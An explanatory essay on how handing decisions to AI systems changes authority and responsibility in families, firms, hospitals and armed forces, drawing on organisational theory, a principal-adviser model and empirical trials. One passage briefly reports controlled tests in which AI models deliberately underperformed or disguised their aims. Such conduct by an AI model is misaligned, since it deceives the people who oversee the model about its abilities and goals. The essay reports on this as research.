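# How delegating decisions to AI changes authority and responsibility in families, firms, health services and armed forces

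## Decisions, authority and responsibility in four kinds of organisation

Delegation means letting another party make or carry out a decision that one has the right to make. Parents delegate to grandparents, owners to managers, patients to surgeons and generals to junior officers. Each arrangement has its own rules, written or not, about who may decide what and who answers for bad results. People now also delegate to AI systems, meaning software that uses a trained model to score, predict, recommend, write or act. Some of these systems only give an answer, while AI agents carry out several steps towards a goal and can act through other software, for instance by sending a message, booking an appointment or moving money. Families, firms, health services and armed forces all use AI systems, which affects who decides, who answers for the result and how people coordinate their work.

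An invented case shows how easily these questions are confused. A woman writes to a hospital to ask for an earlier date for her father's scan, and the AI agent that handles the booking inbox sends a refusal within a minute. She telephones, and the receptionist tells her that the radiology manager decided, since he installed the agent and chose its settings. The manager says the consultant decided, because she wrote the criteria for urgent cases. The consultant says that she never saw the request, and that the receptionist decided by letting the refusal stand when he could have overridden it by booking the earlier date himself. The scan later shows a tumour that would have been easier to treat six weeks earlier.

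### The steps of a decision

All three have a point, because "deciding" covers several acts. Someone gathers information, works out what it means, proposes a course, chooses, carries out the choice and sometimes reviews the result. The standard account of how machines take on such acts is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the selecting stage, a computer with little automation lists the options and leaves the rest to a person. With more, it suggests a single option, and with more still it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk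 who used to book scans and now watches an agent book them has a different and perhaps harder job.

Their model ends when a decision is carried out, so it does not cover review. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) include review in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, which divides decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that where managers do not bear most of the financial results of their decisions, organisations survive by separating management from control, so that no one has exclusive charge of both for the same decision. A small business in which one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge can do without this separation if those people also own most of the business.

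The hospital's agent proposed, chose and carried out the refusal, and nobody ratified or monitored it. Fama and Jensen had in mind managers with interests of their own. A booking agent has no career to advance, but a related problem remains. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare AI delegation with the principal-agent problem, in which the party that receives a task has motives that conflict with those of the party that gave it. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or disguised their aims. A more ordinary problem is a badly specified objective. If the manager told the agent to keep the waiting list short, it could meet that target by turning people away.

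AI can take over any of the steps, and taking over an early one affects the later ones. If an agent sorts a parent's messages from school, the parent still makes the choice, but from the messages the agent put at the top. Tomašev and colleagues add that the need for checks depends on whether the result can be undone. Drafting an email is harmless, but sending it, deleting a database or executing a trade may be irreversible.

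At the end of 2026, organisations use AI systems for all these kinds of work. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes systems that help people write and decide, allocate resources and deal directly with the public. In ride-hailing and logistics, software assigns jobs, decides their order, sets performance measures and enforces rules of conduct, much of which supervisors used to do. Clinicians use AI to help read scans and suggest treatments, and individuals use AI agents as personal assistants. Military teams combine people with AI systems, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) examines who is morally responsible when such teams harm civilians.

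### Authority, power and competence

Authority is a right to direct others. Power is the ability to bring something about, with or without that right, and competence is being good at the task. A parent may have the authority to set a household's internet rules, a fifteen-year-old who knows the router password may have the power, and a neighbour who repairs networks for a living may have the competence.

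Calling an expert "an authority" blurs the difference between expertise and the right to rule, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the word's two main senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes them by the kind of reason each provides. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a directive from someone with the right to issue it gives a reason to act. On the common view, that reason to act does not depend on whether the directive is a good one. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a directive also excludes some of the reasons against following it. If a manager tells an employee to do a job one way, the employee should not refuse merely because another way would be quicker. But the manager's authority has limits, and the employee may still have reason to refuse if the job is dangerous or immoral.

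An AI system can be highly competent and have no authority. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu hold that an automated system has no authority of its own. It can exercise only what a person or organisation with the right to act has granted it, within the limits of that grant. Rules and professional norms help people distinguish what they are able to do from what they are allowed to do. A temporary secretary who finds the safe open, for example, generally knows not to take the money. Software needs explicit controls for this, and Bucci and Lu warn that a system designed without them acts up to the limit of what it can do. If the radiology manager gave the booking agent his own login, the agent could rearrange the whole department's week, though nobody had meant to allow it.

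Bucci and Lu also draw a firm line between advising and executing, and say that a system which only recommends exercises no authority. This seems correct as a statement about rights but less reliable as a description of working life, and they acknowledge that some systems filter or rank options and so shape outcomes without formally deciding them. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that a machine's output can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, though they offer this as a question for research. For example, if a hospital makes a doctor write a page of justification for every departure from the software's advice, the advice can start to work like an order. Economists would say that the doctor keeps formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve the decision, but loses some real authority, the effective control over its content.

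### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of it using a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014, in *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman) examines in detail. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths (the legal and moral forms of liability-responsibility).

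Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt the scheme to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They assume the capacities of a normal adult and use four senses of responsibility, which are causal, role, legal and moral. *Bad, mad, and cooked* takes matching questions from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: what made this happen (causal), whose duty was it to do something about it (role), who is liable (legal) and who is answerable (moral)? The declaration adds a fifth question, about how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The questions have different answers in the hospital case.

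For Porter and colleagues, an actor has *causal responsibility* for an outcome just by being a cause of it. They suggest that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, the consultant's criteria, the manager's settings, the agent's refusal and the receptionist's failure to step in are all causes. An AI system can be a cause in the same way as the storms in the captain example.

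*Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues also ask whether a role is reasonable to give somebody. The description should be clear and suit the context, the person should be able to do what it demands, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Checking four hundred refusals a day is not a practicable role for a receptionist. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways role responsibility can go wrong: no one has it, two people have it, or no one has told the person who has it. Any of the three could explain the telephone calls. For example, the consultant may have believed that reception checked every refusal, while reception had never heard of the arrangement.

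*Legal responsibility*, or liability, is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Its conditions depend on the branch of law. For negligence in common-law countries such as England or the United States, the injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for liability, but *What's my role?* points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The two claims are consistent if the law requires that somebody caused the harm, but not always the party who pays.

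*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame. It requires control (the person could have chosen not to cause the outcome) and knowledge (they could reasonably have foreseen it). Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care for others. The consultant might escape blame if nobody had told her that an agent would apply her criteria unsupervised, but the manager has a weaker excuse because he or she knew.

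Accountability is the duty to explain oneself to someone who can question, judge and impose consequences. It can exist even when nobody is to blame.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this responsibility can pass to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation, between people or machines, as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Porter and colleagues reject talk of transferring moral duties to AI, and suspect that people may use such talk to escape their own duties. Some philosophers deny that AI systems are moral agents on the grounds that they lack consciousness or understanding, but Porter and colleagues argue that the systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. That claim is open to argument, but the law is clearer, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. In practice,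 the hospital can hand over the task of answering requests, but the woman on the telephone has good reason to object if it says it has also handed over the duty to treat patients with care.

### Why a family belongs in the comparison

In families, firms, health services and armed forces, people hold lasting roles, divide decisions among themselves and expect one another to keep to the division. Fama and Jensen call an organisation a nexus of contracts, written and unwritten, that set out each member's rights and the standards for judging performance. Families have many unwritten agreements of this sort, such as who handles the money, who speaks to the school and who may say no to a teenager. However, Fama and Jensen analysed only private organisations that rest on voluntary contracts, and neither children nor conscripts join by voluntary contract. Hart's idea of a role is also loose enough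 to fit families, since he applied it to two friends on a mountain who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps.

They differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Setting | Where authority comes from | Who can leave | Who reviews decisions | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Parenthood, as the law recognises it; agreement between adults | Adults, at a cost; young children cannot | Relatives; courts and child-protection services in serious cases | Nobody has said whose decision it is, or two people each assume it is theirs |
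| Firms | Ownership, employment contracts, company law | Employees can resign, shareholders can sell, customers can go elsewhere | Senior managers, boards, auditors, regulators | Managers serve their own interests at the owners' expense |
| Health services | Professional licences, the patient's consent, statutes and insurance contracts | Staff can resign; patients can refuse or change provider, if they are well enough and have an alternative | Senior clinicians, safety investigators, regulators, courts | Juniors keep doubts about a senior's decision to themselves |
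| Armed forces | Statute, rank and the chain of command | Members only on terms the service sets | Higher commanders, military courts, governments and legislatures | Subordinates carry out a mistaken order without questioning it |

The entries describe tendencies, and the faults in the last column occur in all four kinds of organisation. Tomašev and colleagues write that juniors hesitate to speak up because of the "authority gradient", a gap in experience or rank so large that it blocks communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers later applied it to medicine. They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking. Military discipline deliberately widens this zone. Both ideas also apply to AI agents, since a model that tends to please may follow a poor instruction when an experienced nurse or sergeant would have asked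 what it was for.

The column on leaving draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining in the hope of change. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes his remark that in institutions "from the state to the family" members normally have only voice. It also quotes him as saying that people have often branded exit in politics as desertion or treason. For a soldier, desertion is a crime. A customer who dislikes how a shop's AI agent treats her can try another shop, but the father waiting for his scan may have no other hospital within reach. In that case, a good deal depends on whether anyone who hears his daughter's complaint has the authority to change the date.

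## Whether technology changes organisations or people choose the change

Suppose that a year after the hospital installed its booking agent, receptionists no longer move appointments and the radiology manager settles every dispute about dates. Some staff say that AI changed the hospital, others that the manager did. Both can be right, since an outcome normally has several causes. Calling AI an "agent of change" makes a stronger claim. It implies that the software made the difference, so another hospital that installs it should expect much the same result. ("Agent" here only means a cause. A scoring tool that never acts on its own could be an agent of change in this sense.)

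### Three views of the cause

Markus and Robey (1988), in *Information technology and organizational change*, sorted theories of how computers change organisations into three groups by what each treats as the cause. Under the *technological imperative*, the properties of the technology push organisations in a particular direction, whatever the people in them want. Under the *organisational imperative*, managers choose technology to solve problems they have identified, and they get roughly the effects they planned. Under the *emergent perspective*, the effects arise from the interaction between the technology and its users, so nobody can predict them from the technology or the plans alone.

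If the technological imperative is right, hospitals that install the booking agent will divide authority in similar ways, even if their managers wanted different things. If the organisational imperative is right, hospitals will divide authority differently to the extent that their managers' aims differ. If the emergent perspective is right, two hospitals with the same agent and the same aims could still divide authority differently, perhaps because a confident receptionist at one corrected the agent in its first week and colleagues started bringing her their problem cases.

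Markus and Robey also distinguished variance theories, which relate one amount to another (more computing, fewer managers), from process theories, which explain an outcome by the sequence of events that led to it. They thought researchers had relied too much on variance theories and had neglected the emergent perspective, which could explain why studies kept contradicting one another.

### A forecast from 1958

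Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made the best-known forecast that technology would change organisations. Their article "Management in the 1980s", published in the Harvard Business Review in 1958, used the new name "information technology" and predicted its effects on large firms a generation later. Companies at the time were decentralising and hiring many middle managers, partly because top managers could not keep track of everything. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to remove that reason. Top managers would take back much of the planning, programs and a few specialists would do a lot of what middle managers did, and many of the remaining middle jobs would become more routine and lose status. By 1970, there was a full spectrum of opinion, according to Zannetos and Sertel's *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, with Leavitt and Whisler among those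 who expected centralisation.

For about twenty-five years, the part about middle managers looked clearly wrong. Peter Drucker wrote in *Slimming Management's Midriff* that in many companies middle management had been growing three or four times faster than sales. Then large American firms began cutting middle managers. According to *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), nearly all of the thousand largest claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and people often credited information technology, although earlier research had found that it increased the number of middle managers.

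The 1997 study tries to reconcile these findings by examining who controls decisions, both in the organisation generally and about computing. This might matter because executives who control the computers can use them to remove a layer of managers, while middle managers who control them have little reason to buy software that replaces them. If so, Leavitt and Whisler mistook one way powerful people could use computers for an effect of computers themselves. Their forecast of recentralisation is harder to assess, because a system that lets head office see more can also give branch managers the information to decide more themselves.

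### The same scanner in two hospitals

Stephen Barley's 1986 study is the classic evidence for the emergent perspective. Two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, installed the same type of CT scanner, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body. Barley watched the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists, who run the machines, before the scanners came into use and for almost nine months afterwards. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell what he saw in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

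Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The radiologist told the technologists how he wanted scans done, and often why, and they explained what they had done. Within three weeks he was leaving more to them. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit, and the technologists now knew more about the scanner than most of the radiologists. They taught the new radiologists while trying not to show it, and sometimes interpreted images for them. The new radiologists grew anxious and hostile, blamed technologists for faults in the equipment and retreated to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine decisions about scanning.

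At Urban, both radiologists knew CT, while the eight technologists came from X-ray and other kinds of imaging and had never used a body scanner. The radiologists gave orders, usually without reasons, contradicted them and sometimes took over the controls. The technologists concluded that the orders were arbitrary and kept asking for more, which convinced the radiologists that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the radiologists decided to stay out of the scanning area so that the technologists would become more independent. The technologists followed them to their office with questions and got mocking answers. Two weeks later the radiologists came back and took charge again.

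Relations at Urban improved only after day 105, when the hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors considered least competent and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. These radiologists asked the technologists for help, and each group took direction from the other. But the doctors stayed in the room, and Barley judged that Urban remained more centralised than Suburban.

Black and colleagues explain the difference by relative expertise, and they treat running the scanner and reading its images as separate skills. In their computer simulation, the doctors' share of unfamiliar procedures depends on the ratio of the doctors' operating knowledge to the technologists', raised to a power. They set the power at 2, and any value above 1 means that doctors favour whoever is already better, whereas a value below 1 would mean that they give the weaker group practice. Since people learn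 by doing, the group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, as the doctors did at Urban. Benefits also come quickest in the simulation when the two groups' skills are fairly balanced. The model is a useful account of how the pattern could arise, but its agreement with Barley's observations is not an independent test, because Black and colleagues built it from them.

The comparison counts against a strict technological imperative, because working relations differed considerably between the two hospitals even though they used the same machine. It also counts against the organisational imperative, since Urban's doctors set out to make the technologists independent and made them more dependent. However, the hospitals chose whom to hire, and the different starting teams may account for much of what followed. With only two hospitals, nobody can separate the effect of hiring from that of the other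 differences between them. The study also does not rule out an effect of the scanner itself, since technologists at both hospitals took on more of the operating decisions over time.

Barley's analysis of the share of operating decisions that the doctors made is also disputed. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalysed the data using a transformation suited to proportions, a curve instead of a straight line, and fewer assumed breaks between phases. He found that the two departments had not decentralised at different rates or in different numbers of phases. This result does not challenge Barley's descriptions of behaviour. But the claim that authority shifted at a different pace in each hospital depends on statistical choices. Hunter recommends that researchers say in advance what will count as a "different" outcome, which seems right.

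### Automating work and making it visible

The sociologist Shoshana Zuboff spent five years studying computers in workplaces such as paper mills and back offices. She argued in 1988 that computers automate tasks that people used to perform and also "informate", her word for turning an organisation's activities into information that people can read. The sensors in a paper mill, for example, help to run the machines and also record how well the process is going. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* describes these two effects as the centre of her thesis.

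Who gains authority then depends on who has the record. In *The Limits of Hierarchy in an Informated Organization*, Zuboff (1988) thought workers might take on more responsibility and authority, but could become more alienated if managers kept the information to themselves or if nobody used it. According to the Los Angeles Times' review of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she expected that in the short term managers would use computers to scrutinise workers. The hospital faces the same choice with its booking agent, which logs every request and refusal. It could show the log to receptionists, who might spot patients the agent has treated badly, or only to the manager, who might count how often each receptionist overrides the agent.

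### The same AI tool in many places

Microsoft 365 Copilot both automates and informates. It drafts and summarises emails, and it can turn a video meeting into a transcript that people can query afterwards. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive Copilot for six months. (Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.) Access cut time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change her email habits alone but needs her colleagues' cooperation to change a meeting.

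The technological imperative fits the findings on email fairly well and the other findings poorly. Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. Differences between firms accounted for about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as workers' earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management explains some of this, but they could not observe either, so the gap may reflect managers' decisions or habits that developed among colleagues. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on 56 of the firms, found that as many firms saw significant falls in meeting time as significant rises. Different firms may have put the tool to opposite uses, or the results may be due to chance, which would produce about as many false rises as false falls.

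A trial in English radiology is closer to Barley's setting. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested one AI tool at five National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. On randomly chosen days the tool moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue for a radiologist or specialist radiographer to read. On other days these staff could still see the tool's findings, but it did not reorder the queue. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. No trust showed a significant improvement in the time to a CT scan or diagnosis.

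The tool therefore sped up the step it automated but did not change the rest of the patient's path. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London trust where he works, that the delay came after the report, in steps such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. Managers' intentions were not enough either. Under national guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, yet only 477 scans in the whole trial met that limit. In an earlier and much smaller study without AI, members of the same team had radiographers read X-rays immediately and send patients for a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

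Interviews from the same project give the emergent perspective some support. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the five departments. One department with 13 reporting radiographers already offered same-day CT scans and thought the tool could add little, while a radiologist elsewhere worried that scanning some patients sooner would only delay others. The training had stressed that the tool was an aid and that staff remained responsible for their reports. But radiographers tended to go along with its warnings even when they suspected a false alarm, apparently because they would have to answer for a missed cancer. Holding staff responsible was meant to keep them in charge, but it may have given the software more influence. Stavropoulou and colleagues relied on interviews and, unlike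 Barley, did not observe who made each decision. The trial measured delays, so it cannot show whether authority moved differently at the five trusts.

### Separating AI from budgets, targets and staff cuts

Organisations often bring in AI along with other changes. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital introduced an AI tool. It had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could say how much of the reduction was due to the AI.

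Random assignment is a good way to separate a technology's effects from those of staffing, budgets and management. The English trial switched prioritisation on and off by day so that staffing and capacity would be about the same on both kinds of day, and the Copilot study compared workers within the same firm, under the same budget and managers. These designs work for measuring effects on email and reporting times, but they can miss changes in authority, because a department does not abolish and restore posts from one day to the next. In the Copilot study, only about 12% of close colleagues also had access for the median worker who had it, so there was little reason to reorganise anybody's job.

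Researchers could better test whether AI changes who decides by giving it to whole departments at different dates, preferably chosen by lot, and recording each group's share of decisions and overrides before and after. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used a similar staggered rollout to study an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs, covering more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned to trust the tool, or they may have disagreed less because they were busier and disagreeing takes time. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans had nearly doubled while the total rose by only 16%, which suggests that fewer people were sharing the work. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing radiologists whose workload rose with others whose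 workload stayed the same, all using the same version of the tool.

Some other observations would help where nobody can randomise:

- If authority moved before the AI came into use, the AI's operation cannot have moved it, although plans to buy it might have.
- If similar departments had the same cuts or targets but no AI and changed just as much, the cuts or targets are the likelier cause.
- If staff take decisions back when the system is out of service for a few weeks, the system was probably holding the new arrangement in place. If they do not, it may still have started the change, since people may have lost the skill or the posts may have gone.

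If managers dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work, the staff cut is part of how AI had its effect, not a rival explanation. Whether they would have made the cut anyway matters for blame as well as for research, as in the dispute over the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which followed staff cuts. Dated budgets and minutes can help to establish this. If the hospital had already listed two receptionists' posts for abolition before anyone proposed the booking agent, the agent did not cause the cut, though it may have made the cut easier to carry out.

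## The right to approve and the power to decide

Suppose that, after some complaints, the hospital requires a receptionist to approve every refusal the booking agent drafts. In the first month, the receptionists read the drafts and change many of them. By the sixth month, they approve nearly all of them within seconds. The rule about who decides has not changed, but the agent now settles most requests.

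### Authority as acceptance

Chester Barnard, who ran the telephone company New Jersey Bell, published an account of authority in 1938 that starts from the person who receives an order, which makes it fit this case well. Isomura (2021), in *The Theory of Authority and Communication*, explains that Barnard traced authority to individuals' consent and defined it as the character of a communication that members of an organisation accept. Barnard thought people accept an order only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests. He also described a zone of indifference, within which people obey orders without question. This zone widens the more the rewards of belonging outweigh the burdens. A receptionist who likes her job and has a long queue has little reason to argue with the agent.

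Barnard also distinguished authority of position, which people attribute to messages from a senior post regardless of who holds it, from authority of leadership, which they attribute to a person of superior ability. Someone with both can get people to accept orders far outside the zone of indifference. An AI system can acquire something like both, because management installed it and it is usually right.

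Herbert Simon, who drew heavily on Barnard, defined authority more strictly. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946), a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. A fireman's officers, for example, decide whether he uses a hose or an extinguisher. A line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions is under its authority in that matter, although the accountants are not his superiors. By this definition, a receptionist who approves the agent's refusal without forming a view has accepted its authority, but one who checks the refusal and agrees with it has not, even though the hospital's records would show the same click for both.

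Simon also noticed that specialists influence a decision by supplying its premises. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes him as saying that reasoning can begin only once it has inputs, including values to achieve and facts about the world. If software estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 2%, and the hospital's settings treat only risks above 5% as urgent, the consultant who signs the form has little left to decide.

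Critics complain that Barnard makes authority depend too much on subordinates and overlooks that bosses sometimes compel them. His definition and Simon's also describe whom people follow, and that person may not have the right to give orders.

### A model of approval

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask when a person can have formal authority without real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. In Aghion and Tirole's explanation, a principal can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will usually let it stand if he knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too badly.

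In their model, a principal and an adviser both investigate a set of options. With probability *E*, she learns which is best for her and chooses it. If she doesn't, the adviser may still learn which is best for him, with probability *e*, and he proposes it. On average, his proposal is worth to her a share α of what her best option is worth. She accepts it because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

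Let her best option be worth 1, and let the effort of learning cost her *E*²/2. Her expected payoff is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α − *E*²/2

She gets 1 if she learns the best option, and can expect *e*α from the adviser if she doesn't. Learning is therefore worth 1 − *e*α to her, and she investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected gain, which gives *E* = 1 − *e*α. She investigates less when her adviser is better. The adviser settles a share (1 − *E*)*e* of the cases.

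The table compares a human adviser with an AI system that is informed far more often. The figures are invented.

| Adviser | *e* | True α | α she believes | Her *E* | Cases the adviser settles | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 14% | 0.565 |
| AI | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.866 |
| AI she overrates | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.541 |
| AI she judges correctly | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 45% | 0.613 |

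When the AI replaces the human adviser, the adviser's share of decisions rises from 14% to 81%. The principal keeps every right she had, and she does much better. Losing real authority is therefore not a failure in itself, and it would be bad advice to tell her to go back to checking 64% of cases.

In the third row, the AI's proposals are worth only half as much as her best option, but she believes they are worth nine tenths as much, and she ends up slightly worse off than with the human adviser. In the fourth row, she knows how far to trust the same AI and does better than with the human adviser, because she investigates about half the cases herself.

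The model also gives a value for the right to approve. If she gave that right to the AI in the second row, so that its choice stood whenever it was informed, her payoff would fall only from 0.866 to 0.856. With *e* fixed, she never gains by giving up the right, but she loses little here because she seldom knows enough to use it.

Fixing *e* is the largest simplification in the example. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the adviser chooses his own effort, and he works harder when his principal is less likely to overrule him. This is their main reason for sometimes giving a subordinate the last word. The argument does not carry over easily to AI, since software's effort does not fall when someone rejects its advice. A better reason to let an AI system decide is that its principal is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole show that either condition leads her to look less closely at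 each proposal. They mention company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives and they can do little except approve it.

The example also simplifies by assuming that the principal learns everything or nothing, that every case matters equally, and that accepting a proposal is on average better than doing nothing. The last assumption is doubtful in a hospital, where a wrong treatment can be worse than none. Aghion and Tirole also assume that an adviser who knows nothing says so. A language model may answer anyway, and then the principal cannot tell which of its proposals are based on information.

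### Options, defaults and objectives

In the model, the AI gains real authority because it has more information than the person who approves. How people set up a system can also shift authority, even if the system has no extra information.

The simplest way for an agent to influence a decision that a person must approve is to control which options the person sees, as an agent does when it sorts a parent's messages from school. If the booking agent offers the consultant three appointments and leaves out Tuesday evening because it would mean overtime, she can choose freely only among those three. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she may think she has learned the best option when she knows only the best one on the list. More effort will not help her unless she looks beyond the list.

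How a system describes the options can also affect the decision. A tired registrar would probably respond differently to "low risk, can wait" than to "one chance in fifty of cancer", even though both could describe the same patient.

Defaults work differently, because the person can see the alternatives but must act to get them. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) lists defaults and framing among the ways an AI system can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. It cites Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 work on organ donation, which found that far more people count as donors when the law presumes consent than when they must sign up. When the booking agent first came in, its refusals took effect unless a receptionist stepped in. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop him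 afterwards, but this is difficult enough that she does it only when a great deal is at stake. More poor decisions therefore survive when they are harder to reverse. A receptionist who needs ten minutes and a phone call to override the agent will probably let a patient wait three extra days.

The third route is to set the objective and the thresholds. Suppose the agent scores requests from 0 to 100 and treats scores above 70 as urgent. If the manager raises the threshold to 80, some patients who would have had an early scan no longer get one, though the consultant still signs the list. The manager may see this as a technical adjustment and not tell the consultant. A health insurer could shift authority in the same way by telling staff to keep patients' stays close to the length its software predicts.

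The vendor makes some of these choices before the organisation buys the system. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, tested this with twenty business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercially attractive one. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or halt to find the source. Park asked small models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a recommendation, first neutrally and then with a line about shareholders, competitors or looming bankruptcy, and collected fifty answers each time.

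When asked neutrally, both models recommended the cautious option in every answer. Under commercial pressure, OpenAI's model changed its majority answer in 15 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Anthropic's did so in 1 of 60. Neither model changed its majority answer in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

To find out where such preferences come from, Park compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one before and one after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its developer's values. The earlier version favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas and the later version in 19. In a second test, the models ranked five groups by priority. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. For the later version, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed which group most often came first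 but left the rankings about as unequal as before.

This is good evidence that a vendor's training affects advice on matters a board might consider its own. The experiments do not establish Park's further conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem, because Park deliberately used simple prompts and a firm could write a much fuller brief. Counting reversals also makes models that start near fifty-fifty look flexible. Under pressure, OpenAI's model went from always choosing the cautious option to choosing it 74% of the time on average. The earlier Llama moved less, from 58% to 43% in the dilemmas where it had leaned towards caution, but it counts as having reversed in two thirds of the combinations because it started closer to 50%. A firm's customers may also prefer software that cannot be persuaded to keep the production line running when it has decided to stop it.

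### The system or the people who configure it

Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents shift power to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions, rather than removing it from organisations. On this view, the manager who set the threshold decided all the refusals that followed from it, including those for patients he had never heard of. Shariff proposes to measure the gap between documented and practised authority by comparing decision logs with the official rules, mapping who influences whom and interviewing staff, but has not yet tried the method.

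The people with this power may be outside the organisation. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to an AI system whose limits the vendor has set. A hospital can write instructions and its staff can choose their questions, but neither can change how the vendor trained the system. The hospital's managers are still responsible for the decisions.

The other answer is that the AI system itself gains real authority. A boss influences an adviser by recruiting and training him, yet Aghion and Tirole still say that he has real authority when she accepts his proposal without knowing better. It seems inconsistent to describe an AI system differently merely because someone configured it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that developers and public managers may understand a system's goals without knowing how it will behave in unfamiliar situations.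 If nobody could have predicted that a system would refuse a particular scan, it is odd to say that the manager effectively controlled that decision.

Which of these answers applies should depend on how well the person who configured the system can foresee and change its results. With a simple scoring rule, the manager could work out what will happen to any given request and change it by adjusting one number. He has real authority over those cases, and the software only applies his rule. If the agent instead reads relatives' letters and weighs what they say, he controls its general tendencies at best, and its output settles individual cases in a way that no person controls. Saying that the agent has real authority over those cases describes where control lies and does not make the agent responsible for anything. The manager can still be held responsible for letting it decide.

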